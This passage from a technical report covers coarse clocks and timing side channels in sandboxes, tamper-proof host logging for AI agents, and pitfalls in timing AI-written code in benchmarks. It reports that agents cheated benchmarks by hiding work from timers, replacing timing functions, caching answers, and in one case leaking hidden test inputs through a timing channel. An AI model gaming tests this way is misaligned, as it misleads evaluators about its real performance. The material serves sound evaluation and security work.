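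The blurred counters remain useful for detecting large changes. The host can read them hundreds of times per second. In a test trace, the alarm came less than 1 millisecond late when a program began to overload the cache. Weissteiner and colleagues estimate that the defence would slow a virtual machine by about 0.09%.

Monitoring over very short periods is less reliable. One published monitor uses a threshold of 1,500 cache misses per millisecond. The difference between two blurred readings could be wrong by as much as 2,048, though the error would usually be much smaller. In rare cases, a measurement over a single millisecond could therefore trigger a false alarm or hide a real overload. Over 50 milliseconds, the same rate produces 75,000 misses and the error is at most 3%. Weissteiner and colleagues argue on similar grounds that Cloudflare's detector would still work, but they did not test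 it. They also concede that sudden jumps in the blurred counts could cause errors in detectors designed for exact counts.

TEEcorrelate gives little or no protection when a secret changes a count by thousands, because the random error is too small to hide the difference. It also does not cover counters that several processor cores share.

### A coarse clock inside and an exact one outside

A provider can avoid many of these losses by using two clocks. Code in the sandbox reads a coarse, frozen or virtual clock, while the host timestamps events with a precise one and writes them to a log that the sandbox can neither read nor alter. Read access would give sandboxed code a precise clock again, and write access could let it remove evidence of an attack. To protect audit records, NIST recommends options such as keeping them on a physically separate system, using storage that cannot be overwritten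 and adding digital signatures.

*Tracekit Box* shows how logging can work for AI agents. Each job runs in a microVM without a network card, and commands, connections and file changes must pass through controlled exits on the host. A separate program signs a record of what passes through them, and the agent cannot reach that program or its key. The records, 102 in one demonstration, form a numbered chain, so anyone who checks it can detect a missing or changed entry. The microVM receives the host's time only once, when it starts, but the system is not designed to stop timing attacks.

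A signature shows that a record has not changed since it was signed, but not that the record was true. In the demonstration, another process under the same user account on the host could have signed a false record. Running the signing program under a separate account would reduce this risk, and an independent witness on another computer could detect later attempts to rewrite the log.

The host also misses everything that happens entirely inside the sandbox. If an agent starts a script that runs a hundred commands, *Tracekit Box* records one command and anything the hundred do at the exits. An investigator with exact host times could learn how long the script ran, but not which command was slow or when each one started. A monitor inside the microVM would see more, but *Tracekit Box* rejects this because hostile code could stop the monitor or feed it false information.

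If programs sent numbered events to the host, the host could timestamp them on arrival and recover some of the lost timing information. This would help with ordinary debugging, although a hostile program could withhold or delay its events. On a runtime with a frozen clock, the provider would also have to ensure that sending an event does not update the clock. Otherwise, code could get a new time reading whenever it wrote to the log.

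Investigators also need a way to match the two sets of records. A program that uses virtual time may log an error at second 12 when 40 seconds have passed on the host's clock. If both logs give the event the same number, investigators can match the entries exactly. If the host records only occasional pairs of virtual and real times, they can narrow the error down to the period between two pairs.

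### When exact times reach the customer

Two clocks offer less protection if the provider shows the exact times to customers, since a customer may have written the hostile code. Cloudflare includes processor times and total times in customers' logs. It also sends them to Tail Workers, programs that process the records of other Workers, so a customer can collect them automatically. An attacker who runs the same code repeatedly could get one measurement per run, without noise from the network between the attacker and Cloudflare.

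More detailed traces would give an attacker more measurements. Cloudflare is looking for a safe way to show the length of computing spans to the nearest millisecond or so, which would let developers find the slow function in the earlier example. But the attack that Schwarzl and colleagues ran on Workers enlarged a cache timing difference to about 1.17 milliseconds, large enough to appear in such a trace. With many spans in one run, the attacker might no longer need a remote timer. Cloudflare could show exact lengths only for code that it runs in a separate process, or round the lengths more coarsely for all other code.

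Providers of hosted models have also returned exact times, sometimes without telling customers. Gu, Li and colleagues report in *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, an earlier version of their audit, that the server timings they found were often in undocumented header fields, the technical information sent with a web response.

Server timings leave out the network delay, so they can make cache hits easier to recognise. For GPT-4o mini, a detector's average precision rose from 0.79 with the customer's timings to 0.86 with the server's. It rose by only 0.01 to 0.02 for Fireworks and OpenAI's embedding model, and fell by 0.01 for Lepton. On Replicate, where only server timings were available, the detector separated hits from misses almost perfectly, with an average precision of 1.00.

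Rounding these header fields to the nearest millisecond would do little to hide cache hits, because caching a long prompt saves tens or hundreds of milliseconds. The provider can keep the exact figure in its own log and remove it from the response. Customers can still time the response themselves, so this makes measurement less convenient but does not stop a shared cache from leaking information.

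### What official rules require

Official rules on logging allow a coarse clock. NIST's control for timestamps, AU-8, requires audit records to use the system's internal clocks and to give the time in Coordinated Universal Time or with a known offset from it. Each organisation chooses the precision. NIST gives tens and hundreds of milliseconds as examples of how closely a system's clocks might agree with a reference clock, not of the smallest step of a timestamp. A related control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-45 System Time Synchronization*, requires organisations to synchronise clocks within and between their systems.

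FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, sets the precision in AU-8 at one second, according to Cloudaware's *AU-8 Time Stamps (L)(M)(H)*. A clock with a 100-millisecond grain is well within that limit, but a frozen clock may not be. If a program computes for 30 seconds without input or output, its last log entry could carry a timestamp 30 seconds old. A provider could meet the requirement by using the host's timestamps for the official record. One second is also a long time for an investigator, since it could contain 5,000 events spaced 0.2 milliseconds apart.

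In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article specifically requires the start and end date and time of each use only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It sets no precision for those times. The requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices.

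## What evaluations lose

Evaluators run AI-written programs in the same kinds of sandbox that providers use for tool processes, so a clock designed to limit timing leaks can also prevent evaluators from measuring a program's real speed. How much this matters depends on what the test measures.

| Evaluation | Typical durations | Effect of a 1-millisecond clock grain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of code that a model wrote | Microseconds to minutes | Large for a single short run |
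| Latency and throughput of the model itself | Tens of milliseconds to minutes | Small |
| Tasks with a time limit | Minutes to hours | Negligible |
| Tests where only correctness counts | Any | None |

One evaluation can fall into two rows. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific programs, then timed the results. A millisecond error is about one part in 29 million of the agent's eight hours, but it could matter when the evaluator times a short program. A millisecond error makes no difference to the time horizons that the evaluation group METR calculates. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) defines these as the task length at which a model has a given chance of success, such as 50%.

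Tests of correctness need a clock only to stop programs that hang, although virtual time can break them by setting off timeouts too early.

### Time limits

Unlike the clock's resolution, long delays can change the result of a task with a time limit. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) doubled a one-hour limit because the shorter limit disproportionately cut off the slowest models, which would have biased a comparison of models by size. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) capped tokens and did not compare time limits between models, because one model needed up to 32 hours to process the same number of tokens.

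Delays that hide cache hits would use up a time limit in the same way. If a provider holds each answer for 268 milliseconds, as in the earlier example from Mirage, an agent that calls the model 1,000 times loses about four and a half minutes, or 7% of a one-hour limit. The evaluator should enforce the limit with the host's clock, not a frozen clock inside the sandbox.

### Repeating a short run

Suppose a benchmark compares two functions that take 40 and 50 microseconds, using a clock with a resolution of 1 millisecond. A single run of either function usually reads 0. By the earlier formula for coarse clocks, averaging single runs takes about 7,700 readings of each function to distinguish the two at three standard errors.

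A quicker method, also available to web developers, is to time a thousand back-to-back runs of each function as one block. The two blocks take 40 and 50 milliseconds, so the clock error is at most 2.5% and the evaluator can easily tell the functions apart. On a clock with a grain of 100 milliseconds, the same precision requires 100,000 runs of each function, which take 4 and 5 seconds.

An attacker who can repeat an operation under the same conditions gains precision in the same way, so a coarse clock slows benchmarks and attacks alike. The provider has to separate the two by other means, for example by running benchmarks with a precise clock on a machine that has no other tenants.

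### What repetition cannot repair

A program's first run is often slower than later ones, and repeating the run can hide this. In one Accelerate Bench task, an agent changed a quantum simulator to load some libraries only when it needed them. After another change made those libraries unnecessary for the test, deferring the loading made the program more than six times as fast. The benchmark started a new process for each simulation and included the loading time. Running a thousand simulations in one process would have loaded the libraries only once and hidden most of the gain.

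Repeating a measurement can also change the work being measured. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026) timed a GPU program that fills a table in memory. In a second run on the same table, the entries would already have been there, and the benchmark would have timed a faster lookup instead, so it used a new table for each run.

Timing many runs together hides a rare slow one. If one of a thousand 40-microsecond runs takes an extra millisecond, the total rises from 40 to 41 milliseconds, and that increase is about the size of the clock error.

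Deliberate delays bias the average measured runtime, and more runs don't remove the bias. If a sandbox delays each result by an average of 100 milliseconds, programs that take 40 and 50 milliseconds appear to take 140 and 150. The first program is 1.25 times as fast as the second but appears only 1.07 times as fast. The evaluator can correct for this only if they know or can measure the average delay.

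Measurements in virtual time can miss the effect of the hardware entirely. In Accelerate Bench, one version of a molecular simulation ran 2.12 times as fast as the original with four threads, but only 0.71 times as fast with one. A deterministic system that runs one thread at a time and counts instructions would hide this difference. To make results easier to repeat, the benchmark *COFFE* (2025) counts processor instructions instead of measuring time, runs each program 12 times and drops the highest and lowest counts. However, a program that uses memory more efficiently may not score any better.

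### How benchmarks time generated code

Many recent benchmarks ask models to write GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a GPU and are unrelated to operating system kernels. They include *SOL-ExecBench*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), and *CUDABeaver* (2026), which tests debugging. HPCAgent-Bench covers both GPU and CPU code.

| Benchmark | Before timing | Timed runs |
|---|---|---|
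| SOL-ExecBench | 10 warm-up runs; fixed GPU clock speed | 50 in each of 3 trials, with the cache cleared before each run |
| CUDABeaver, for one group of tasks | 3 warm-up runs | 100 in each of 10 launches, with the cache cleared before each run |
| HPCAgent-Bench | 1 warm-up run | 5 on each of 4 hidden inputs, in most of the reported results |

HPCAgent-Bench also compares the old and new running times with a statistical test. If the test does not confirm a difference, the benchmark records a speed-up of 1, meaning no change. This happened for 215 of 8,764 correct results.

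These precautions are necessary because a GPU's clock frequency changes. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) reports that it typically varies by 5% to 15% between measurements taken minutes or hours apart. In one session recorded in *What Irregularity Costs*, it rose from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz. If a benchmark timed all runs of one program before all runs of another, such a rise could make the second look up to 80% faster even if the two were equally fast. Alternating between the programs largely avoids this error.

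Some variation remains even with careful timing. When Liu and colleagues submitted the 32 unmodified programs to their own benchmark, the measured speed-ups ranged from 0.923 to 1.017. Rescoring the same submissions changed an agent's overall score by about 1.5 points out of 100.

Agents' results vary between runs far more than clock readings do. Budanaz and colleagues had the same model optimise the same text-search program 20 times, and the results ranged from half to 100 times the original speed. They calculate that the smallest speed difference that can be reliably detected from one attempt at each of 40 tasks is between 1.3-fold and 2-fold, depending on the model. A clock error of 2.5% hardly matters in such a comparison.

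### When the difference is too small to measure

Some benchmarks also contain improvements that are too small to measure reliably with any clock. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) re-timed 740 reference solutions from three benchmarks on four types of cloud machine. The solutions met the benchmark's own standard in every test for 411 of 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency, 39 of 102 in GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf. In SWE-Perf, the median solution changed the running time by 0.03%, while measurements of the same task typically varied by 1.41 percentage points.

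In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) re-examined four benchmarks that had run each program one to six times. They ran the ordinary and supposedly faster solutions to 1,538 tasks 30 times each, and only 6.11% of the supposedly faster solutions were significantly faster. In a sample of 308 that were not, 99 contained no meaningful improvement. The other 209 contained a plausible one, but the test inputs were too small to show it.

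Larger inputs make real improvements easier to see and reduce the effect of a coarse clock. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained models to write faster programs and generated larger tests for this purpose. The time by which 95% of test runs finished rose from 0.145 to 1.296 seconds. A 100-millisecond error is 69% of the first figure and 8% of the second.

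### Timing from outside the tested process

A program that runs in the same process as its timer can interfere with the measurement. In SOL-ExecBench, the evaluators flagged 14.5% of their own agent's submissions for cheating. Some programs moved work to threads or GPU queues that the timer did not cover, some replaced the function that reports elapsed time, and some computed the answer once, stored it and returned it in every timed run.

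Fresh inputs for each run prevent speed-ups that depend on repeated inputs. In HPCAgent-Bench, one program appeared 5,309 times as fast as the original when the inputs stayed the same, but only 20 times as fast on new ones. The inputs also need to cover different cases. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) describes a kernel meant to replace negative numbers with zero. It returned its input unchanged, passed because the test contained no negative numbers, and recorded a 374-fold speed-up. With more varied tests and a faster, more realistic baseline, the average speed-up of the best model tested fell from 1.43 to 0.88.

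A timer in a separate process or on another machine is harder to tamper with. It also lets the evaluator keep the exact readings outside the sandbox, as with host logs, so the sandbox doesn't need a precise clock. HPCAgent-Bench's source check flags any program that reads a timer.

Running the tests on separate machines also avoids competition for the processor. Chambon and colleagues first timed programs on the computers that were training the model. When they timed the same code again, its rank against a fixed set of human solutions moved by an average of 41 percentage points. They switched to a dedicated cluster but still had to correct for gradual changes in speed. The correction raised the rank correlation between old and new timings from 0.54 to 0.96.

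External timing includes the time taken to start the program and communicate with it. If a container takes 300 milliseconds to start, programs that run for 40 and 50 milliseconds take 340 and 350 in total, and a 1.25-fold speed-up looks like 1.03. The evaluator can start the container first and measure only the time between sending the input and receiving the output. Alternatively, the evaluator can time an empty program and subtract the result, which removes the average overhead but not its variation.

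For short GPU kernels, the delay before the host receives the result can be longer than the computation. *What Irregularity Costs* reports that the host needs about 130 microseconds to wake up after a kernel finishes, so the benchmark times several kernels together and divides the total by the number of kernels. Whether the measured time should include start-up depends on how people will use the program. Liu and colleagues leave out compilation, but in a text-generation task they include loading the model, saving its progress and restarting in a new process.

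An agent may also need timings while it works. Budanaz and colleagues supplied them through an external scoring tool. Without it, agents' programs ran at 0.88 times the speed of those written by agents with full access to feedback. The tool reported only the speed-up, but this still created a timing channel. One agent tried to learn the hidden test inputs by submitting a program that paused for a time calculated from them. The attempt gained nothing because the final test used different inputs.

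### When the deployed system runs at a different speed

An evaluator who tests a model on a private server may measure different response times than customers experience. On a live service that uses Mirage, the evaluation could trigger delays, because benchmarks often send the same instructions followed by hundreds of different questions. The evaluator would then record slower answers than most customers get.

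An evaluator who repeats a prompt to get a steadier average may end up timing cache hits. A test on a lightly loaded server can also miss much of the slowdown from separate caches.

Precautions that make a test repeatable can also make it less realistic. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) found that a profiling tool's default clock setting made the same GPU kernels run 1.82 to 1.84 times slower than in normal use.

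These differences can affect scores as well as response times. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same Claude model scored 6 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks, when its containers had no resource limits than when they had strict ones. Anthropic also noticed, but did not measure, changes in success rates with the time of day, probably because the model answered more slowly when traffic was heavy. The company advises readers to be sceptical of score differences below 3 percentage points unless the test conditions match.

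An evaluator should therefore record at least the following:

- **Clock:** which clock supplied the times, its grain, and whether the provider froze or jittered it. In *SANTA++* (2026), two clocks disagreed by 2.0% to 2.35% over whole experiments.
- **Boundaries:** when timing started and stopped, and whether it included start-up, compilation or network travel.
- **Runs:** the number of warm-up and timed runs, their order and their spread.
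- **Hardware:** the processor model, clock speed, number of cores, memory limits and other work on the machine.
- **Service:** the date and time, the load if known, the state of the prompt cache and any deliberate delays.
- **Time limit:** its length, and whether it included time spent waiting for the model.

Customers often can't see a provider's cache rules or the delays it adds, so an outside evaluator may have to ask about them. Without that information, the evaluator can repeat the test at different times and with new prompts, but can't tell whether a slow answer came from the model or from a defence.
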